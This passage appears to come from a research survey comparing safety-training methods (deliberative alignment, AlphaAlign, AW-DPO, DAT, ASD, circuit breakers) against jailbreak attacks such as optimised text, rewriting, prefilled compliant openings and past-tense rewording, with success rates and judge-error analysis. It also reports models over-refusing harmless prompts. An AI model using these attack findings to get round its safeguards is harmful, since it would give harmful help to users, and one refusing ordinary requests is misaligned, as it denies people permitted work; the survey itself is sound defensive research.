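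*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that thinking time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model may be able to apply a security instruction to an ordinary input but not to one that an attacker has made unrecognisable. Adversarial training makes such inputs more familiar, so extra thinking should add the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, thinking time can strengthen adversarial training but not replace it. Less robust models also benefited from extra thinking when the researchers weakened the attacks, which supports this explanation.

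The benefit also depends on who can read the chain of thought. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each 100 tokens had an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful passage would be about 10% in 1,000 tokens and 63% in 10,000.

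This is a serious limitation for open models, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, but Wu and Xiang warn that attackers may still be able to extract it or exploit models that use tools while they reason.

### Imitating safe reasoning or rewarding it

Deliberative alignment uses both SFT and reinforcement learning, so its results don't show how much each contributes. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two on the same prompts. The prompts came from STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 examples with policy-based reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In SFT, the model imitated this reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning t and answer y to each prompt x, and training maximised

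average of R(x, t + y)

where the reward model R scores the reasoning and the answer together.

The table shows results for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for Qwen3 8B with thinking switched on. SafeChain is another dataset of safe reasoning. AttaQ scores run from 0 to 1, AIR-Bench measures the share of harmful requests refused, and the last two columns give percentage accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Higher scores are better in every column.

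| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
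| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores, but the choice of SFT dataset mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3 considerably less safe, while SFT on STAR-1 came fairly close to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also used a reward model that had learned from preference data SFT didn't use.

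SFT transferred poorly between model families. On IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 on the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the dataset's reasoning, which came from DeepSeek-R1 and so suits models derived from it.

Jia and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, and a model can score well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the STAR-1 dataset and tested it on difficult prompts. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same dataset raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Imitating another model's safety reasoning can evidently damage safety training that already works. Jia and colleagues also note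 that they tested no targeted adversarial attacks, so their results apply more to harmful requests than to jailbreaks.

### Rewarding only the decision

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, dispensed with written examples of safe reasoning altogether. They assumed that a model has already learned during pretraining what is harmful and only needs an incentive to use that knowledge. Their prompt tells the model to assess the safety of a request in a marked passage and then answer. Training needs only a label saying whether each request is harmful. The rewards are

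harmful request: r_f × V_f + r_a × V_r

harmless request: r_f × V_f − r_a × V_r + H

V_f is 1 if the output has the required format, and V_r is 1 if the final answer contains a stock refusal phrase. The constants r_f and r_a set the sizes of the two rewards. H rewards helpfulness. A reward model scores several answers to the same prompt, and each answer that isn't a refusal earns

H = max(0, (score − mean score) / standard deviation)

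If the standard deviation is 2, an answer that scores 3 points above the mean earns 1.5, and one that scores below the mean earns nothing. None of these terms scores the content of the reasoning, so the model has to find reasoning that leads to the right decision.

AlphaAlign needed fewer than 200 training steps. The table compares it with SFT on generic refusals, SFT on safety reasoning, and circuit breakers. All figures are percentages.

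| Model and training | Attack success, fixed jailbreaks (WildGuardTest) | Attack success, rewriting | Attack success, optimised text | Harmless requests answered (CoCoNot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 31.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 | 88.9 |
| SFT on refusals | 18.5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 86.5 |
| SFT on safety reasoning | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 74.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 14.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 87.3 |
| AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
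| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 27.1 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 96.3 |
| SFT on refusals | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.3 |
| SFT on safety reasoning | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 89.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 98.9 |
| AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.1 |

On the 3B model, AlphaAlign was the safest method and also answered more harmless requests than any other. On the 7B model, even SFT on refusals cut the success rate of both kinds of searched attack to below 1%, so these attacks were too weak to show a benefit from reasoning. The optimised-text attacks may also have been poorly suited to AlphaAlign's models, because these models begin their responses with a safety assessment. An adaptive attack that targeted the assessment might succeed more often.

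The clearest advantage over SFT is in handling harmless requests. Penalising unnecessary refusals directly seems to work better than relying on the model to infer from examples which requests to refuse. General ability also fell in one case, where Llama 3.2 3B lost 8.3 points on a mathematics test.

The experiment did not test the same rewards without the written assessment, so the rewards may have contributed more to the improvement than the reasoning did. In the *SHALLOWDEFEND* experiments, removing the assessment reduced safety much less than removing the explicit decision.

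Another method rewards the reasoning separately from the final answer. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B on 30 prompts, half of them harmful. On harmful prompts, the safety of the final answer determined three-quarters of the reward and the safety of the reasoning one-quarter. They used evolution strategies, which make slightly altered copies of a model, score them and shift the model towards the better ones. They also added a penalty for moving far from the original model. The training prompts included a safety instruction that the test prompts left out, as in their GRPO run on the same model.

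The trained model gave unsafe responses to 9.9% of test prompts, down from 15.4%, and its accuracy in mathematics barely changed. Under the most effective of 20 rewordings, compliance fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. GRPO had barely helped, but the two methods used different training prompts and amounts of computation, so the difference in results may not be due to the optimiser.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

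A model can reason correctly about safety and still give an unsafe answer. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first used SFT to train models on a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts paired with step-by-step reasoning. About 15% of the remaining failures combined correct reasoning with an unsafe answer or incorrect reasoning with a safe one. Ordinary DPO compares whole outputs, so it can't target the faulty part.

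Their method, AW-DPO, has the model write several outputs for each prompt. A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, of the answer and of the whole output. Pairs of outputs whose overall scores differ enough become the preferred and rejected examples. Let d_reasoning be the difference in harmfulness between the two passages of reasoning, and d_answer the difference between the two answers. The loss is

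L = w_reasoning × L_DPO(reasoning) + w_answer × L_DPO(answer)

w_reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

w_answer = d_answer / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

Each DPO term covers only the tokens in its own part, either the reasoning or the answer. If the rejected reasoning is 1 point more harmful than the preferred reasoning and the rejected answer is 4 points more harmful than the preferred answer, the weights are 0.2 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the answer. Most of the training signal then goes to the answer.

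The next table shows attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over 20 ways of rewording SORRY-Bench requests. All the models started from versions that had only been pretrained.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general data | 39.7 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| Safety SFT | 26.0 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
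| Safety SFT, then DPO | 9.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| AW-DPO | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Adding reasoning to safety SFT helped every model, and helped Llama 2 and Mistral the most. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning helps models resist harmful requests disguised in new ways. DPO without the reasoning stage was nearly as good as AW-DPO on the two newer Llama models, but it protected Llama 2 and Mistral much less against requests translated into other languages. These succeeded 26.4% of the time against Llama 2 after DPO and 4.1% after AW-DPO. For Mistral, the rates were 13.4% and 1.7%.

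The averages make every model look somewhat safer than it is. They include encoded requests, which succeeded less than 1% of the time against the pretrained Llama 2, probably because it couldn't decode them. AW-DPO differs from the DPO baseline in both its reasoning data and its loss weights, but it was still safer when Hu, Datla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with each loss. Their main comparisons don't measure over-refusal.

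In another test, the AW-DPO models remained safe despite added text designed to make them skip their reasoning. This complicates the explanation, because training on reasoning may improve a model's refusals even when the model writes no reasoning before an answer.

Hu, Datla and colleagues also tried to show that existing refusals don't depend on reasoning. In the first 11 layers, they disabled the 10% of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning question was true. Probes trained on the altered models could no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, but still separated safe from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This shows that models can recognise openly harmful text without much reasoning, but not that they can recognise a well-disguised request in the same way.

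### When thinking makes a model less safe

The strongest contrary evidence comes from switching thinking on and off in the same model, so the weights are identical. Latif and colleagues did this with four sizes of Qwen3, using 1,636 plain harmful requests. The last column also counts harmful text in the chain of thought.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) | Rise in unsafe answers (points) | Rise in unsafe reasoning or answers (points) |
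|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The rise in unsafe answers at 8B may be noise. If thinking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.0535). When harmful reasoning also counts as unsafe, the rise is much clearer at every size. This matters for open models because users can read the reasoning. Jia and colleagues also found that thinking made Qwen3 8B less safe on AttaQ, where its score on requests involving deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

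In tests by Latif and colleagues, thinking also didn't help Qwen3 recognise requests disguised by unfamiliar wording. When requests were reworded in the style that worked best against each model, the four model sizes complied with 92.6% to 95.3% of them without thinking and 97.9% to 99.1% with it.

OLMo 3 shows a similar pattern. Its Think and Instruct models were trained from the same pretrained model, and Think gave more unsafe answers than Instruct at every stage of training. After the final stage, the difference was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and neither is likely to be due to chance. However, unlike in the Qwen3 comparison, the two models were trained with different data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause.

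Ri and colleagues also tested four open models with thinking on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each mode, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The majority decision to comply or refuse stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 3 7B Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both types, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Thinking did not consistently make any model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

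### Reasoning about the task and reasoning about the policy

These results can be consistent with the gains from deliberative alignment because the models are reasoning about different things. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers and reward them for finding a solution, so the models learn to use their chain of thought to do whatever the prompt asks. A model that treats a harmful request as another such problem may reason about how to fulfil it, and its partial solution then makes a compliant answer more likely. Deliberative alignment instead trains the model to reason about whether the policy allows it to help.

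Several findings fit this explanation. Phi-4-Reasoning and its more capable variant did well on reasoning tests but were much less safe than Hu, Datla and colleagues' models, which had been trained to reason about harm. In the *SHALLOWDEFEND* experiments, telling Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent before replying made it safer even without further training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* offers a compatible hypothesis, that extra thinking can help a model apply a safety rule only if the model already tends to follow it.

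Latif and colleagues describe a conflict between completing tasks and refusing as a plausible explanation, but say they haven't identified it as the cause in their models. To test it directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to reason about mathematics and another to reason about both mathematics and a safety policy. They could then test each copy with thinking on and off, using the same disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. If the explanation is right, thinking should make the first copy more compliant with both kinds of prompt and help the second tell them apart.

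## Which methods hold when all face the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from tests in which a method's developers chose the attacks, requests and judge. Two studies from 2026 come closer to a common test. Hu and colleagues, who developed DAT, attacked several defended versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who developed ASD, repeated much of this test with their own software and added their own models.

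### Five attacks on the same two models

Both studies used five attacks: an optimisation attack, a rewriting attack with 20 attempts per request, 1,000 randomly altered copies of each request, 1,000 answers to the unaltered request, and 1,024 natural prompts per request that a diffusion model wrote in advance. An attack succeeds on a request if StrongREJECT's judge scores at least one answer above 0.5.

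The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The figure before each slash comes from Hu and colleagues, and the figure after it from Akhondzadeh and colleagues. A dash means the study did not test that model.

| Model and method | Optimised text | Rewriting | Small random changes | Plain request, repeated | Natural prompts | Best of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 39 / 59 | 30 / 70 | 99 / 100 | 33 / 37 | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
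| CAT | 4 / – | 13 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 88 / – | 88 / – |
| LAT | 9 / 11 | 15 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 96 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 / 0 | 9 / 48 | 56 / 59 | 13 / 14 | 92 / 92 | 94 / 98 |
| MixAT plus optimised text | 4 / – | 3 / – | 2 / – | 1 / – | 77 / – | 77 / – |
| DAT | 8 / 2 | 8 / 38 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 32 / 15 | 36 / 47 |
| ASD | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 3 | – / 5 | – / 0 | – / 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, undefended | 92 / 91 | 45 / 92 | 98 / 99 | 27 / 29 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
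| CAT | 9 / – | 14 / – | 11 / – | 0 / – | 92 / – | 93 / – |
| MixAT plus optimised text | 5 / – | 2 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 75 / – | 75 / – |
| DAT | 5 / 6 | 0 / 35 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 11 | 18 / 44 |
| ASD | – / 0 | – / 3 | – / 0 | – / 1 | – / 11 | – / 14 |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 1 | – / 1 |

Hu and colleagues found that optimised text succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests against every defended model. A developer who tested only this attack on Llama would rank circuit breakers (3%) ahead of DAT (8%). But at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 94% of requests against circuit breakers and LAT, 88% against CAT, 77% against MixAT and 36% against DAT.

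Circuit breakers also did much worse than the other defences when attacked with small random changes. This attack makes 1,000 tries at each request, so even a tiny chance of success per try helps it.

### How much depends on the natural prompts

In Hu and colleagues' results for CAT, LAT and MixAT on Llama, the best-of-all rate equals the rate for natural prompts alone. Natural prompts therefore succeeded on every request where any of the other four attacks did.

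DAT's lead over MixAT comes from its resistance to natural prompts, the kind it trains on, and would disappear if those attacks were excluded. On Llama, MixAT's rates for the other four attacks add up to 10%, so those attacks together broke between 4% and 10% of requests. The same calculation gives 8% to 18% for DAT. On Qwen, the ranges are 5% to 7% for MixAT and 5% to 8% for DAT. MixAT has a similar advantage against optimised text, because this version of it trains on some.

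The natural prompts are still a reasonable test. Every model faces the same prepared set for each request, with no search against the target. An attacker with such a set could reuse it against any model, so a defence that fails on 77% to 94% of requests has a serious weakness.

The comparison between CAT and DAT is also better controlled than the others. Hu and colleagues trained both and matched the number of parameter updates, although on Qwen they ran DAT's continuous attacks for 40 steps and CAT's for 20. For circuit breakers, LAT and MixAT, they used models released by other researchers. Differences between those models may therefore come from their training data and settings as well as from the methods.

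### Why the same DAT models have two scores

Both studies tested the same released DAT models. Hu and colleagues measured best-of-all success rates of 18% on Qwen and 36% on Llama, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 44% and 47%.

The rewriting attack explains most of the gap. Its success rate against DAT rose from 0% to 35% on Qwen and from 8% to 38% on Llama. No other attack's success rate on Qwen differed by more than three points between the studies. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' results, the other four attacks together broke at most 19% of requests on Qwen and 17% on Llama, so rewriting must have broken at least 25 requests on Qwen and 30 on Llama that no other attack broke. On Llama, the success rate of natural prompts fell from 32% to 15%, which offset part of the increase.

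Both studies gave the rewriting attack a nominal budget of 20 attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. The attack's success also depends on which language model writes the prompts and how the software uses the target's replies. Hu and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B as the attacker. Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't name theirs but report that their implementation was significantly more successful. They caution that ASD's overall advantage depends on this attack's implementation and budget.

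Against undefended models, the earlier version of the attack succeeded on only 45% of requests for Qwen and 30% for Llama, compared with 92% and 70% for the later version. Its low success rates against defended models were therefore poor evidence that those models could resist rewriting. Against the later version, circuit breakers failed on 48% of requests and LAT on 56%. These two studies tested MixAT only against the earlier version, so its 3% failure rate may be too favourable.

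DAT still did much better overall than LAT and circuit breakers in both studies. The ranking of these three methods is more reliable than their individual scores.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. Against Vicuna 7B, an older open model, rewriting initially succeeded on 64% of requests and a fictional-story attack on 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five answers per request, rewriting fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. They also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause. A defence could look strong against either attack if researchers gave that attack too small a budget.

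### Small changes in software and prompts

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that inserting a single space between the request and the optimised text reduced the attack's success rate on undefended Qwen from 91% to 83%. An optimisation attack searches for a particular sequence of tokens, and an extra space can change how the software divides the text into tokens.

*AdversariaLLM*, the toolkit that Hu and colleagues used, corrects several errors of this kind. On some models, the corrections raised the measured success rate by up to 28% with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The toolkit's developers also found that common software can change a model's answers when it processes several prompts together, even if tokens are chosen without randomness. Only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched those it gave when prompts were processed one at a time. With the developers' own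 version of the software, 71% matched.

The wording around a request can matter more than these technical details. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 520 harmful requests while adding or removing parts of the prompt. Two of the models were versions of Zephyr 7B, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. When the prompt included an instruction about how to begin the answer, an attack using optimised text succeeded on 95% of requests for the SFT version and 19% for the DPO version. Without the instruction, the rates were 54% and 33%, which reduced the gap from 76 points to 21.

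The same instruction had an even larger effect on encoded requests, raising their success rate against the SFT version from 0% to 96%. The model may have been unable to decode the requests, in which case many of the apparent successes would have been agreement with no useful content.

Machado and colleagues' other models differ in their starting points and training data, so the study doesn't rank SFT, DPO and RLHF. But it shows that the difference between two models can depend heavily on one sentence in the prompt.

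### Why ASD's low rates may not carry over

Of the methods used on their own, ASD has the lowest best-of-all rates, at 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied two rounds of ASD to the released DAT model for Qwen, the rate fell from 44% to 1%, but the resulting model also refused many harmless prompts.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used different requests for training and testing, but ASD trained on nearly every family of attack in the test. Each round of training drew on about 228,000 attempts, which for Llama included repeated plain requests. The results therefore show that ASD's robustness carries over to new requests, but they do not show whether this holds for new kinds of attack.

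This matters most for the rewriting attack, which ASD's training included and DAT's did not. Without that attack, the best-of-all rate on Qwen would be 11% or 12% for ASD and between 11% and 19% for DAT. On Llama, it would be 8% for ASD and between 15% and 17% for DAT.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tried one attack not used in ASD training, in which they supplied the first words of a compliant answer. With eight tokens, the ASD and DAT versions of Llama both complied 9% of the time. With 16 tokens, the rates were 13% for ASD and 11% for DAT.

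Selecting the best round also biases the 8% figure for Llama downward. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained the model for ten rounds and reported the seventh because, of the rounds they fully evaluated, it had the lowest best-of-all rate on the test requests themselves. The ninth and tenth rounds scored 14% and 16%. Even without selection, 8 successes on 100 requests would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

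A further experiment used the same initial attacks to compare ASD with a version of SFT that trained Llama to answer an attacked request with its own earlier answer to the same request without the attack. After one round, the best-of-all attack success rate was 51% for SFT and 98% for ASD. After three rounds, SFT reached 2%, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. ASD without its benign anchor reached 1% after one round and answered none of the harmless prompts. Attack success rates alone therefore can't show which training objective is better.

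### What is missing for SFT, RLHF and DPO

The main table includes ordinary safety training only in the two undefended models, both from 2024. Their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their best-of-all rates of 100% show that this training was not enough, but the result reflects the developers' data as well as their methods. The table has no version trained with SFT on a large set of disguised requests or with DPO on safety pairs, and no model trained to reason about a safety policy.

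Other studies partly fill the gap for DPO. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared DPO with three steering methods, which alter a model's activations while it runs instead of retraining it. They gave every method the same number of examples from the same safety dataset and tested three models, including Qwen2.5 14B.

A role-play jailbreak succeeded an average of 41.1% of the time against the original models, 2.7% after DPO and 30.8% with the best steering method. For an instruction that discourages refusals, the rates were 28.8%, 1.7% and 19.8%. The other two steering methods made almost no difference. Further training on ordinary instructions weakened DPO's protection. The role-play jailbreak then succeeded 43.6% of the time against the DPO models, compared with 73.5% for the original models after the same training.

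Hu, Datla and colleagues also found that DPO worked well against 20 fixed rewordings. These studies show that DPO can protect models well against prepared jailbreaks when its training pairs are about safety. They don't show how well the same models would resist attacks that search for a working prompt, or a thousand natural prompts per request. Steering also differs from circuit breakers, which change the model through training, so Guan and colleagues' results don't settle whether DPO is better than representation-level training.

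### Errors that a shared judge can leave in place

Hu et al. and Akhondzadeh et al. both used StrongREJECT's judge, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain why their scores for DAT differ. The judge's errors could still affect both sets of results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers checked 6,642 answers that this judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

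That share can't be applied directly to the table, because a request counts as broken if even one of many flagged answers is truly harmful. False alarms can still add up over about 1,000 answers per request. DAT and ASD have low rates, so this can't have happened often with their answers, but the judge may make more errors on another model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this error with other models.

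In one test by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, a prompt asked the ASD version of Qwen for a post encouraging gambling addicts to take payday loans, and the model wrote that they should never take them. The judge scored this answer 0.56, just above the threshold for harm. ASD's training also used the same judge to select attacks and the answers to train on. ASD may therefore have learned to avoid whatever this judge flags, and a different judge would give a more independent test.

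The choice of judge can also change which model looks most vulnerable. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models against five families of attack. Llama 3.1 8B appeared most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, but Mistral 7B appeared most vulnerable under a judge that assessed the content of the answers.

### What a fair comparison would need

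A fair comparison would train copies of one current model, each with a different method, on the same harmful requests and harmless prompts. The methods would include SFT, DPO and RLHF with good safety data, as well as safety reasoning. Researchers would repeat each training run, since Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They would choose the final checkpoints using separate requests and compare methods at the same over-refusal rate.

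The test would need at least one family of attack that none of the methods had used in training, including multi-turn attacks. It would also need attacks designed for each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks of this kind, some of them written by people, defeated most of the defences.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at several budgets, along with the rate for plain requests given the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues measured such a baseline by sampling 50 answers from Llama 2 7B, at a high temperature, for each of 160 plain requests. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks tested on the same requests in an earlier study reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, but the small gap suggests that much of a sophisticated attack's success can come from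 repetition.

Researchers should also check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each combination of model and attack, including answers it marked as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged answers before counting a request as broken, which would reduce the effect of isolated false alarms. If researchers published which requests each attack broke, others could recalculate the best-of-all rate with any attack left out, instead of estimating a range from the separate rates.

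## Whether the gains are deeper changes or pattern matching

DAT, a form of adversarial training, and ASD, a form of consistency training, did best in a comparison of several methods against the same five attacks. A model can achieve a low attack success rate by recognising what the user wants, or by learning to give a stock reply to anything that resembles its training attacks. In the second case, an attacker only has to find a prompt that looks different.

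### Four meanings of depth

"Deep" safety training can mean at least four things:

- Later in the answer: the model can still turn back to a refusal after it has begun to comply.
- Further inside the network: training changes how the model processes a request, and not only the last step, in which it picks a word.
- Broader across wordings: the model still refuses when a user puts the same request differently.
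- Grounded in recognising harm: the model refuses because of what the answer would help someone do, and not because of words that often occur in harmful requests.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Circuit breakers change representations inside the network, yet natural prompts still succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 3 8B. SFT on recovery examples taught the same model to recover when the start of its answer was supplied, but left it almost as weak as before against multi-turn attacks. Lyu and colleagues also found that training a model to recover at the start of an answer carried over only partly to later positions.

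### One reply to almost every request

Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain harmful requests and counted how many different replies each model gave. The last column of the table repeats the best-of-all rates from their five-attack test.

| Model and training | Different replies among 100,000 | Share of the most common reply (%) | Best-of-all attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
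| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 99,699 | 0.03 | 100 |
| DAT | 268 | 99.66 | 44 |
| ASD | 99,981 | 0.01 | 14 |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | 77 | 99.89 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 67,289 | 2.37 | 100 |
| DAT | 161 | 99.74 | 47 |
| LAT | 93,916 | 0.78 | 96 |
| Circuit breakers | 91,614 | 0.56 | 98 |
| ASD | 72,999 | 4.75 | 8 |

After DAT, Qwen gave the same reply in 99.66% of its answers. The reply was probably "Sorry, I can't do that.", the only flat refusal it gave to XSTest's harmless prompts. DAT's loss rewards a prescribed refusal, which may explain the repetition, whereas ASD's loss matches all the ways the teacher might refuse. Training towards refusals doesn't always cause this repetition, since LAT also trains towards them and its replies stayed varied.

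### What happens to the other refusals

Repetition alone doesn't show that a model has learned only one sentence. It may have become more inclined to refuse in general and simply prefer one wording. To separate these possibilities, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took a fixed set of texts and computed how probable each text was under each model, as a reply to 26 plain harmful requests. The score of a text c for a request x under model m is

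s_m(x, c) = (1/T) × Σ log p_m(c_t | x, c_<t), summed over t = 1 to T

T is the length of the text in tokens, capped at 16. The table shows how much training changed this score from the original model's. Every model receives the same texts, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a model samples.

| Model and training | Its own usual refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
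|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, one round of SFT, no benign anchor | +0.70 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, one round of ASD, no benign anchor | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.22 | −0.77 |

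A shift of +4.03 means a typical token of Qwen's stock refusal became about 56 times as probable after DAT. Every other refusal became far less probable, so DAT did not make refusing more likely in general. ASD raised the probability of all three groups of refusals on both models.

The last two rows are the best evidence that the loss causes this difference, because those models trained on the same attacks with the same judge and filters. SFT raised only the model's usual refusals, even though its training targets were the model's own answers to the plain requests rather than one fixed sentence.

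The size of a shift is a poor measure of robustness. DAT lowered the score of harmful answers on Qwen by 105.8 and ASD by only 0.83, yet the DAT model was easier to break. ASD's shift of −0.83 per token is still enough to make a 16-token opening about 600,000 times less probable. The test also uses plain requests, so it doesn't measure how models behave under attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues add that the column for a model's own refusals is based on only one or two sentences per model.

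A model's probabilities can also improve without any visible change in its behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to use DPO to teach refusals to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one run, the model learned to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one in almost every training pair, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair, so other harmful answers can remain more likely than the refusal.

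### Continuing from a compliant opening

To test whether the trained models could recover from a harmful opening, Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected 59 harmful answers that the original Qwen had given to 30 requests. They gave the trained models the first 1 to 16 tokens of each answer and sampled eight continuations of each opening.

With no supplied opening, both the DAT and the ASD model almost always refused. When the opening was eight tokens long, the DAT model no longer refused directly, while the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases. The ASD model refused more often at every length tested, although its lead narrowed as the openings grew longer. In one case, it completed a sentence offering a covert tracking script and then wrote "Just kidding, that's illegal".

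When the DAT model failed to refuse, it complied in a minority of cases. More often, it stopped after a few words or kept repeating the same token. A model can therefore be bad at recovery and still not give the attacker the harmful answer, as happens when circuit breakers produce broken text.

ASD's advantage did not carry over to Llama. With eight supplied tokens, the DAT version of Llama explicitly refused 16% of the time and the ASD version 6%, while both complied equally often. This counts against the claim that ASD teaches recovery in general, because on Llama it raised the probability of every group of refusals tested without making the model better at recovering.

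### Whether refusals carry over to new wording

Models can also fail when nobody tampers with the answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to change only the tense of 100 harmful requests, with 20 attempts per request. With GPT-4 as the judge, attack success rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. With a stricter judge, the success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. A single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, so repetition explains only part of the result.

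R2D2, which had been trained against optimised text, rose from 23% to 98%. GPT-4o showed a similar contrast between kinds of attack. Optimised text prepared on another model succeeded against it 1% of the time, compared with 47% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had apparently blocked a known attack without making refusals depend on what the user was asking for.

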